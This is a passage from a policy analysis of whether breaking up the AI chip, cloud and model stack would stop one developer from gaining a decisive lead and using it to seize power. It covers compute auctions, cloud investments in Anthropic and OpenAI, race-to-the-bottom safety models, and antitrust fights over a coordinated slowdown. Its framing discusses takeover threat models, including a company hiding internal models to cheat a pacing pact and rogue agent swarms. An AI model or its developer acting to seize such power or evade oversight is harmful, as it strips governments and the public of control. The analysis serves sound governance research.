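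This evidence can go out of date quickly. The benchmarks measure tasks with answers that are easy to check, which is very different from measuring the ability to seize power. METR said it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. If research does speed up a great deal, seven weeks could be long enough to matter, and the past two years of close races would no longer reflect current conditions.

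### A chip maker that could choose the leader

A dominant chip maker is the most important of the cases that are harder to classify. Suppose one company makes nearly all AI chips, as Nvidia does, and demand exceeds supply. It has 100 chips to sell to two equally good developers. If it sells 50 to each, neither gets ahead. If it sells 80 to one and 20 to the other, at the same price per chip, the favored developer gets four times as much computing power. The chip maker's market share and revenue are the same either way, and the market for models might not change for a year.

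The chip maker has market power and no capability lead, but it could give a lead to somebody else. The price test gives an odd result here, because a competitive price might not prevent that. In a shortage, the price would rise until demand matched supply. The chips would go to the highest bidders rather than to buyers the seller chose, and the richest developer might still end up with 80 units. A regulator who instead held the price down to the cost of production would lengthen the queue and make the seller's choice of buyers matter more.

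A chip maker has good commercial reasons not to favor one developer. Several competing developers are better customers than a single powerful one, which could demand discounts or design its own chips. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has tried to choose which developer leads. These reasons weaken if the chip maker owns part of a developer, or if a government tells it whom to supply. A regulator worried about either situation would need to know how many chips each developer received, which nobody could work out from market shares or model scores.

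## What separation does to the inputs behind a capability lead

In the chip maker example, the favored developer got ahead because it had more computing power. A developer also needs money, research methods, skilled staff and data, and its own AI does more and more of the research. Separating chips, cloud computing and models would affect each of these inputs differently. For simplicity, this section assumes a strict rule under which no company may own businesses in more than one of these layers or hold shares across them.

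### Computing power goes to whoever can pay

Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power for AI. Three integrated companies keep 30, 30 and 20 units for their own developers and rent the remaining 20 to two independent developers, which get 10 each. Lawmakers then separate the stack, so the three companies sell their model businesses and rent all 100 units to the highest bidders.

If every developer spends its whole budget on computing, the price settles where their combined budgets buy exactly the 100 units available. Each developer's share of the units then equals its share of the combined budgets. Suppose one developer has $50 billion and five others have $10 billion each. A unit costs $1 billion, and the richest developer gets 50 units. If instead four developers have $25 billion each, they get 25 units each.

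| Situation | Units per developer | Largest compared with next largest |
|---|---|---|
| Before separation | 30, 30, 20, 10, 10 | Equal |
| After separation, one developer has half of all budgets | 50, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 5 times as much |
| After separation, four developers have equal budgets | 25, 25, 25, 25 | Equal |
| After separation, budgets match the old allocation | 30, 30, 20, 10, 10 | Equal |

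The same rule can give one developer a huge advantage in computing power, remove every advantage, or change nothing, depending on who can pay.

Real budgets also change with success, because a developer that earns more from each unit can bid more for the next one. An auction by itself therefore tends to favor whoever is already ahead. Anthropic's revenue for each dollar it spent on computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If four developers start with 25 units each, one earns twice as much per unit as the others, and all four put their whole revenue into each auction, the stronger developer gets 40 units in the next round, then 57, then 73. Investors would probably lend to the others before it went that far, and the others might improve their models.

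An integrated company can interrupt this process by continuing to supply a developer that loses money. Before separation, the developer with 20 units keeps them even if its model is poor, but afterward it would have to outbid the leader for them.

One objection to this argument is that an integrated company already faces the market price. If Google keeps a unit of computing power for its own developer, it cannot rent that unit to Anthropic. If Google cared only about profit, it would keep the unit only when its own developer could make more from it than a customer would pay, and an auction would allocate the unit in the same way. SpaceX seems to have made a similar calculation. It bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, whose models compete with Claude, yet it has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of computing power.

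Separation would change the allocation of computing power mainly where the owner has some other reason to keep its machines, such as protecting a search business or believing that having the most capable AI will be worth more than any rent. People worried about a decisive lead should care about the second motive. A rich independent developer could have it too, and would then bid far more for computing power than that power could earn from customers.

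Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had the most because of the chips it designs itself. But these companies also use their chips for search, advertising and cloud customers, and Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers. The integrated companies' own developers may therefore have a smaller share than the 80 units in the example.

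Long contracts would delay any effect of separation. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it leaves the capacity idle. The figures come from the prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), which the company amended on November 2. The Microsoft contract runs until 2033 and the Amazon contract until 2036. Unless the law cancelled these contracts, whoever bought the cloud businesses would have to honor them, and Anthropic, one of today's leaders, would keep its access to that capacity for years.

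Separation might also reduce total computing capacity. Google and Amazon build data centers partly for their own AI, and an independent cloud company might build fewer. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. At that rate, cutting the additions by a fifth would set them back about three months. Everybody's research would be slightly slower, and a lead of a given number of months would be a slightly smaller advantage. No advocate of separation proposes it as a way to slow research, and contracts like Anthropic's give an independent cloud company plenty of reason to keep building.

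### Money from the cloud companies

The cloud companies have invested heavily in the developers that rent from them. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may add up to $15 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, which draws on the same prospectus. Amazon owns roughly 9 percent of the company and holds notes convertible into another 11 percent. Google has invested about $23 billion, has promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets performance targets, and owns at least 6.6 percent. Contracts cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, but each investor can waive its own cap.

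A strict rule would forbid all of these stakes. Anthropic and OpenAI have received the most money of this kind, so the rule could weaken them, but Anthropic needs the money less than it once did. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept about 66 percent of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. That is nearly $11 billion, while computing power for training, research and internal use cost at least $5.9 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic's share sale could raise as much as $100 billion, more than twice what Amazon and Google have invested in it so far.

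Separation gives a follower fewer ways to raise money. Anthropic was a follower when Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in it. GPT-4 was then the best model, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024. Amazon's money can't have been the only cause, and Anthropic might have released the model without it. But a cloud company that doesn't want to depend on one developer has a good reason to finance another, and a ban on cross-layer stakes would prevent that investment.

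The ban would also take away the money that integrated companies spend on their own developers. If Google had to sell its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, search profits would no longer fund it. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes how Microsoft gained the freedom to build models that compete with OpenAI's. Under strict separation, Microsoft would have to choose between that project and Azure, and it would probably choose Azure, which had revenue of $33.2 billion in a single quarter.

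So while independent developers lead, removing this money would probably widen their lead, because the leaders can increasingly fund themselves. If an integrated company were ahead, separation would have the opposite effect, because it would stop a company like Google from using search profits to outspend every independent developer.

### Research methods

A tie between layers can also transfer know-how, as it did between OpenAI and Microsoft. Until 2026, Microsoft had an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology and received research as well as finished models. Under the agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, it keeps a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had set up a "wind-down process" for transfers of frontier research. From now on, OpenAI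 will share only what Microsoft needs to sell the products.

Most of this change looks healthy under competition law. OpenAI can sell through any cloud, although its products still go to Azure first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell on Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would breach the old contract. But the change also means that Microsoft, which has the money and the machines to become a serious rival, will learn less about how the best models are made. If know-how spreads more slowly, followers take longer to catch up.

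The same agreement made exclusive access less likely. An older provision, the "AGI clause", would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built artificial general intelligence, which the companies defined as a highly autonomous system better than humans at most economically valuable work. The clause would have narrowed access at about the time a lead could become dangerous. Without it, a second large company has a right to OpenAI's models until 2032, however capable they become. It is unclear from Microsoft's summary whether the license covers models that OpenAI uses internally and never sells. A rule against cross-layer ownership would probably not forbid such a license, but a drafter who wanted to cut every tie between cloud and models might ban it without realizing that it makes exclusive access less likely.

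Cloud companies also learn about the developers that rent from them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud providers have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", and FTC staff raised a similar concern about sensitive information. After separation, a cloud provider would no longer have a model business that could use what it learned. This would protect small and leading developers equally well from having their secrets copied.

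### Staff and data

Separation would have little direct effect on staff, because engineers can leave a developer whoever owns it and take much of what they know with them. A developer cut off from its rich parent might not be able to match the leader's salaries, and would then lose some of its best people to the leader. A company that owns both chips and models can also have its engineers design each for the other, which is one of Google's strengths. But Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so much of this cooperation can happen by contract.

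Cloud and model companies have sometimes combined without a merger. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a model developer, and paid to license its models instead of buying the company. A rule that only examined share purchases would have missed this deal, but a rule that barred cloud companies from developing models would have prevented those engineers from doing that work at Microsoft.

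The effect on data depends more on who owns the applications than on whether chips and cloud are separate. Google's search engine and Meta's social networks produce data that an independent developer can't collect. A rule that split only chips, cloud and models would let one company own both search and models, while Jayapal's framework would keep AI companies out of search and social media. Under that framework, OpenAI would still have its ChatGPT users' conversations, so followers such as Google and Meta would lose more data than the leader. The loss might be small if Goldstein and Salib are right that well-designed practice problems now matter more than large numbers of users.

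### The developer's own AI

A developer's own AI differs from the other inputs because the developer makes it instead of buying it from another layer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR researchers confirmed in November that the models on sale are rapidly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and added that these skills are getting harder to measure. Any developer can buy the models on sale, but each has its newest model to itself until it decides to sell it.

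No rule about who owns data centers would change that. Separation could affect the use of AI in research only through computing power, since a developer needs chips to run its AI researchers. A leader with 50 units could run twice as many as it could with 25. If the leader's AI is also better at research, each unit is worth more to it than to anyone else, so it has a reason to outbid everyone in the auction. Separation therefore would not reduce the leader's advantage in this input and may increase it.

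### Renters and owners since 2024

Some leading developers rent their computing power and others belong to companies that own it, which allows a rough test of these arguments. The table compares these developers, using Epoch AI's index for their track records.

| Developer | Source of computing power | Shareholders from other layers | Record since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Microsoft, about 24% | In front for at least 19 of the 28 months to June 2026 |
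| Anthropic | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google | Amazon, about 9%; Google, at least 6.6% | Ended GPT-4's lead in February 2024; set a new record in November 2026 |
| Google | Owns it, with its own chips | Part of one company | In front for 23 days from November 18, 2025, and otherwise mostly behind |
| xAI | Owned most of it before SpaceX bought the company | Part of SpaceX | Equaled the score of OpenAI's o3 in July 2025 |
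| Meta | Owns it | Part of one company | About three points behind the leader in April 2026 |

Developers that rent have been ahead most of the time. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That was as close as Google had come to the top since February, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were still ahead. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above Astra.

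The order may have changed since. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists three more Google models and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, all released between November 10 and 18. On the other main index, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon probably never led, because it came out a day after Fable 5.2. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* nevertheless reports that Fable had "moved past" it.

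Owning the most hardware has therefore not been enough to lead. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a yardstick, and Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than 1 million. Google and Meta, which have their own AI laboratories, together owned roughly a third of the world's AI computing power.

This comparison covers only five companies, and many other things could explain who led, such as OpenAI's year-long head start with GPT-4. Google and Meta don't give their own AI developers all of their machines, so those developers may have had less to work with than OpenAI did. Epoch AI has only uncertain estimates of how much Google's and Meta's developers get.

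The biggest weakness of the test is that the renters are not really separate from the owners. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from about 27 percent after the restructuring of October 2025 to 24 percent in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). But the money passing between them has grown. Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in one quarter, against $24.1 billion in the whole previous fiscal year, and OpenAI has agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Anthropic's models, and those sales made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic may have led because integrated companies gave them money, machines and customers, and the test can't show how they would have done without that help.

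A developer can take the lead without owning its computing power, so forbidding such ownership would not prevent a lead. If the rule applied at present, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose some investors, but Google, xAI and Meta would have to break up. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies could favor their own models over Claude, and separation would remove that danger for a developer that topped the index in November. Smaller independent developers would benefit too, and some of them might grow into challengers. Still, the most immediate effect would be to weaken three of the companies most likely to catch the leaders.

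### The best case for separation

The ranking could easily change, and the strongest argument for separation starts with an integrated company in the lead. Google owns more AI computing power than anyone else and could give its own developer far more of it. Suppose one company owns 60 of the 100 units, uses 30 for its own models and rents out the other 30. If it believed the race was nearly won, it could stop renewing its customers' contracts and double its developer's computing power without raising money or asking anyone's permission, and its rivals would lose 30 units.

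After separation, the same developer would have to buy those 30 units on the market, where rivals would see the price rise and could bid against it. It also couldn't use search profits to pay for them. Separation would therefore reduce one company's ability to create a sudden lead. This matters most in the case people fear, where progress is so fast that a lead of a few months is decisive.

Separation could also give followers more equal access. Cloud companies with a duty of neutrality and no investments in particular developers would have to offer everyone the same terms, including startups like the one in Ramzanali's incident. But a leader that orders more would still get more. Suppose cloud companies must fill an equal fraction of every order during a shortage. If the leader orders 80 units, four followers order 30 each and only 100 exist, the leader gets 40 and each follower gets 15.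 Equal access would help followers that have money but can't find a seller, but it wouldn't help followers that can't pay.

The last argument for separation is that it would make oversight easier. When a company trains models on its own machines, nobody outside has to know how much computing power it is using. A developer that rents computing power has a supplier that knows exactly how much it uses and can refuse an order. With the identity checks that Ramzanali recommends, the supplier would also know who was behind the order. An independent cloud company, unlike Google, would have no model of its own to favor when deciding whether an order was dangerous.

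Some suppliers already have a contractual right to withdraw capacity from an AI developer. SpaceX expects to deliver full capacity to Anthropic in December 2026, for about $3.1 billion a month. Once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Without separation, SpaceX could use that right to hurt a competitor. A separated supplier would have less reason to do that, and a regulator could more easily trust it to act as a check.

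But a supplier rarely wants to turn away its biggest customer. OpenAI's payments were almost 11 percent of Microsoft's sales in the September quarter. Microsoft did not say how much of that was for cloud services, but if all of it was, it would equal 30 percent of Azure's revenue. A separate Azure might therefore depend on OpenAI much more than Microsoft does now, and a company that could lose that much revenue would have a strong motive to believe that an order was harmless.

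The leader can also split its orders among suppliers. Anthropic buys computing power from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda and leases machines from Broadcom, so no single supplier knows the total. Outsiders know what they do mainly because Anthropic is selling shares, and even its prospectus leaves the total blank. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* compares press estimates that range from $518 billion to $807 billion and don't count the same things. OpenAI has put off its own listing until next year. To spot an unusually large concentration of computing power, a regulator would need reports from every supplier, which it could require without separating the stack.

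### What stays in the leader's hands

A supplier can see how much computing power a developer orders without knowing how the developer uses it. Anthropic uses one pool of computing power for both research and customers and doesn't disclose how it divides the pool. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, serving customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's computing bill, and training, research and internal use for at least 66 percent. If Anthropic stopped serving customers and moved that capacity to its own projects, the computing power for those projects could rise by as much as half, and its suppliers' invoices would stay the same.

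Separation also leaves the model intact. When a company sells its AI business, the buyer gets the weights and the engineers who know how to improve them. A business that was three months ahead of its nearest rival before the sale is still three months ahead afterwards, less any time lost to the reorganization. The buyer can keep the newest model off the market for as long as it likes, and its chief executive, like the previous owner's, decides which employees may use it without restrictions.

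## Whether competition among developers prevents a decisive lead

Someone who favors separation could accept that the leader would keep its model and still expect rivals to catch up. Suppose the rule works as its supporters hope, so that every developer rents computing power on the same terms, new investors take the place of the cloud companies, and four or five developers compete. The argument that this would protect a country from a seizure of power has four steps:

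1. Competition keeps leads short, because rivals copy or overtake whoever is ahead.
2. A government can then buy AI that is nearly as good from another company, so it depends on no single supplier.
3. Rival developers have the skill to notice that a company is preparing a bid for power, and a commercial reason to expose it.
4. If the company makes the attempt anyway, the state can use the rivals' AI to resist.

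### What rivals could do for a government

The attack on Hugging Face in July shows the value of a second supplier. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Hugging Face could not use Anthropic's models to analyze the attack because their safeguards block many questions about cybersecurity. It used Z.ai's downloadable GLM instead. A government with only one supplier could be left without help in the same way, and its supplier might refuse deliberately.

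Switching also has to be quick. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, the technology writer Cory Doctorow (2026) says he asked makers of AI gadgets at a trade fair what they would do if their chatbot provider raised its prices, and all of them said they could change providers with a click. An army that had tested its weapons and trained its officers with one company's model would need much longer, so it would have to keep a second supplier's model in regular use.

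Rivals could expose a plot only if they could see signs of it. They can test the models a company sells but not those it keeps for internal use, and a rival's accusation is easy to dismiss as a sales tactic. Exposure would also achieve little if the head of government were part of the plot.

Competition protects against a seizure of power if defenders can stop an attacker whose AI is as good as theirs. They may not be able to stop hacking, because the attacker needs only one weakness and the defender has to find them all. More developers also means more people who could attempt to seize power. Suppose the head of each developer has an independent 2 percent chance of making an attempt. With one developer, the chance of an attempt is 2 percent, and with five it is nearly 10 percent. Competition would then reduce the danger only if it cut an attempt's chance of success to less than about a fifth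 of what it would be with one developer. It might well do so, since a lone developer would face no comparable AI.

### Contestable markets and level races

William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig called a market contestable if newcomers can enter and leave it without losing what they invested. Even a single seller in such a market has to keep its price near cost, because a higher price would attract a competitor. The market for AI models does not meet this strict definition, since a developer that fails cannot recover what it spent on training. People also use "contestable" more loosely, for a market in which any company might take the lead. Parity instead means that no company is far ahead.

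| | The leader is a year ahead | Everyone is within a month of the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers often take the lead | A different company dominates each year | Old and new companies keep trading places |
| The same companies always lead | One company dominates for good | A few established companies stay level |

A competition authority would generally prefer the top row. Someone worried about a decisive lead would prefer the right-hand column, even if the market were a comfortable group of established companies closed to newcomers. They would disagree most about a market where a different company dominates each year. Customers would get steadily better products, but each winner would have a year in which nobody could match its AI. Yearly turnover gives no protection if one winner can use its lead to end the competition.

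Separation mainly removes obstacles to entry, so it could make the market more contestable without directly limiting how far the winner gets ahead of other developers.

### What theories of innovation imply about leads

Economists have long argued about whether monopolists or competitors innovate more. They have mostly focused on the speed of innovation, but their theories also have implications for the size of leads.

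Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that large companies with market power are good at innovating because they have profits to spend on research and can expect to keep the rewards for a while. Eventually someone with a new kind of product displaces them, a process he called creative destruction. On this view, a leader's profits help extend its already large lead, but the lead is still temporary. That is reassuring for customers, who can wait for the next product, but much less so if one temporary lead is enough for a company to gain a decisive strategic capability.

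Kenneth Arrow made the opposite argument in 1962. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year from the best model, and a better model would earn $14 billion. The leader would gain only $4 billion a year from building the better model, because it would replace the old one. A newcomer would gain the whole $14 billion, so it has a much stronger reason to invest. This replacement effect suggests that leaders invest less than followers, and that followers overtake them.

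The replacement effect weakens when rivals are close. If the leader expects a rival to launch the better model anyway, it expects to lose its $10 billion whatever it does, so it has as much to gain from the new model as the newcomer does. The effect also would not restrain a leader who wanted strategic power, because a model that can overpower a state would not replace anything the leader already has.

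In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues tried to reconcile the two arguments. They compared the patents of British listed companies between 1973 and 1994 with the amount of competition in each industry. Innovation was highest at moderate levels of competition and lower at both extremes, so the graph is an upside-down U. Goldstein and Salib's claim that some market power helps innovation relies on this line of research.

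In their explanation, the effect of competition depends on whether companies are equally advanced. When two equally advanced companies compete fiercely, both earn very little, so each innovates faster to get ahead. A company that has fallen behind has less reason to innovate, because catching up would put it in the same fierce competition.

Fiercer competition could lengthen leads instead of keeping them short. Suppose that each month, if two companies are level, there is a 20 percent chance that one pulls ahead, and if one is ahead, a 20 percent chance that the other catches up. They will be level about half the time. If fiercer competition raises the chance of pulling ahead to 40 percent and cuts the chance of catching up to 10 percent, they will be level only a fifth of the time. Aghion and colleagues found wider technology gaps in the more competitive British industries.

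Their theory is better at predicting how often some developer leads than how large the lead is. It assumes that a laggard can always copy older technology, so nobody gets more than one step ahead. Something similar has been true of AI so far. Rivals usually catch up within weeks, and there is no sign yet that the laggards are giving up. But if the leader kept its best methods secret, the assumption would fail, and nothing in the theory would limit the gap.

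### Why close rivals may take more risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI in which speed comes at the expense of safety, whereas economists usually count faster innovation as a benefit. Each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

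A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. The e stands for enmity. Teams with an enmity of 0 don't mind who wins, while teams with an enmity of 1 think a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities, that the leader is ahead of the nearest follower by L, and that it chooses safety level s. The follower could win by lowering its own safety to just under s − L, and winning would then be worth about s − L to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). It will hold back only if s is no higher than L / e, so the leader chooses exactly that:

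winner's safety level = L / e, up to a maximum of 1

With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when the lead is 0.5 and 90 percent when the lead is 0.1. The table gives the average chance of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Teams know everybody's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
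| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, more teams or more enmity between them makes a disaster more likely. They were surprised to find that more information does too. A team that knows it has a close rival cuts more corners. The danger is lower when skill matters more relative to risk-taking, and doubling the spread of capabilities has the same effect as halving the enmity.

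The model cannot show whether competition prevents a decisive lead, because it assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, which makes even the smallest lead decisive. It does show how much harm close competition could do if it fails to prevent one. The model has other serious limits, though they matter less here. Each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to the others. Safety always slows a team down, although in practice an unreliable AI system is also harder to sell. A disaster hurts every team equally, whereas in *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of an AI race, only the careless developer bears the risk.

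Cotra makes the same point about real companies. Keeping several developers at the same level would protect against one of them becoming too powerful, but she warns that "a tighter race means less slack to do alignment and control". A developer with a one-week lead, for example, would lose it by spending a month on extra tests. Cotra adds that such a balance would be hard to engineer precisely.

Competition can also reward caution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company asks recruits to tell the employers they rejected which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them. He says other companies then become much more interested in those practices. He acknowledges that there is also real commercial pressure against caution, and that a company that sets a good example while leading the field also speeds up the whole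 field.

Close rivals also sometimes choose to slow down. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Leads have been so short that a company could easily lose its place by waiting that long.

### When companies can watch each other

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh wrote two papers in 2026 about races in which companies can respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* models two companies that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. A company continues as long as further progress would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the risk of disaster it adds. For example, it would continue if another month of work added 3 percent to its profits and carried a 2 percent risk of disaster. A rival's progress never makes continuing less attractive, so the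 better of the two companies' models always ends up at least as advanced as a monopolist's would.

If each company can immediately see when the other stops racing, both eventually stop, because each knows that the other will follow. If they find out too slowly, both may keep racing until there is a disaster. But when the companies only partly trust each other, faster detection can at first tempt each to wait for the other to stop.

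*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the best AI model is ahead of it. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high enough, they pace themselves purely out of self-interest, and in between either can happen. When they pace themselves, a company that has fallen behind works at full speed until it draws level, while the leader goes a certain distance beyond what safety research supports and then waits. Because the follower can catch up while the leader waits, the companies can be both cautious and evenly matched.

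This cooperation is harder to sustain if companies hide their internal models, because a company that can keep its progress secret for longer can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and so is more tempted to cheat. Information about rivals' progress therefore helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model but hurts in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's, where nobody has a chance to respond. Real developers can respond, which favors Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the companies in that model want only profits, and it omits the possibility that one of them might want to overpower a government.

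### The fight over a coordinated slowdown

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, told an interviewer he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. Anthropic later raised the idea of a coordinated pause, and in June Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one.

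The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, says a court could see a pact to slow AI as an agreement to limit output or innovation. A statute that shields joint research gives only partial protection.

Amodei nevertheless called for a slowdown on September 12. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI was improving much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce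 the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He wrote that the American government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on October 7 that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

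OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it. On September 18, four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down competing products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on the executives' public statements. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew of the legal risk, but they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

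The Trump administration was hostile to an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports FTC chair Andrew Ferguson's personal opinion that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, took a milder view and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

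Several former officials also thought existing law was enough. Lina Khan said that AI was not exempt from current laws, and Jonathan Kanter, who once held Woodward's job, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. A 2014 policy statement already reassures companies that share technical information about cyberattacks. But according to Mondaq, it does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a slowdown would require.

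Critics outside government called the plan a cartel. The American Conservative argued that a slowdown would let the leading developers cut their enormous spending on training without fear that a competitor would overtake them. It compared the evaluators to the published freight rates that railroad cartels once lobbied for, which made it easy to catch members secretly cutting prices. Doctorow thinks customers switch chatbots too easily for any developer to recover its costs, and that only a pact could free the companies from a race none of them can win. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

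These criticisms show that the companies would profit from a pact, but not that they want one for the profit. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, von Thun says many of the safety views are "very genuinely held", although the companies have a commercial stake in them. The comparison with railroads doesn't establish the companies' motive either, because a price cartel and an honest safety pact both need a way to catch members who cheat, as Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden models suggests.

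The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects antitrust experts' views on safety agreements. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One doubted that a court could weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings, and the Court rejected that defense. Another expert recalled a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that hurt competitors.

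A pact among the leading developers to slow down could reduce the risk of a decisive lead while increasing market power. If it worked, a lead of a few months would be worth less, and the pact would help keep its members level. But customers would wait longer for better models, and newcomers would find it harder to challenge the members. A company outside the pact, or a member that cheated undetected, could also build a lead while the others held back.

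Amodei has since put more emphasis on legislation. On November 30 he proposed rules that would include a 60-to-90-day pause before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested the government should be able to block training or releases. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. If a law set the pace, developers would not have to agree on it among themselves, which would remove much of the antitrust problem.

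Separating the AI stack would not remove the worry that regulation puts newcomers at a disadvantage. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that big developers could absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models could not. According to Ya Libnan, no new laws had followed in the 11 weeks since Amodei's first essay.

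## What competition law can reach, and measures aimed at the lead itself

Antitrust law matters to a slowdown because it restricts what competitors may agree on. It does far less to restrain a single developer that gets far ahead. American judges worry that punishing a company for winning would make other companies try less hard, so a developer can build an enormous lead without breaking any competition law.

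### Why being far ahead is legal

Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids monopolization, which is not the same as having a monopoly. The Supreme Court defined the offense in a 1966 case against Grinnell, which had bought control of the three largest companies offering monitored alarms. According to LexPlug's case summary, *United States v. Grinnell Corp*, a company commits the offense if it has monopoly power in a relevant market and acquired or kept that power willfully, as opposed to growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".

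Neither element of monopolization fits a developer that trains the world's best model and uses it only in its own offices. It has no customers for the model, so there is no market for it to monopolize. If it got ahead because its researchers were better, its lead comes from a superior product.

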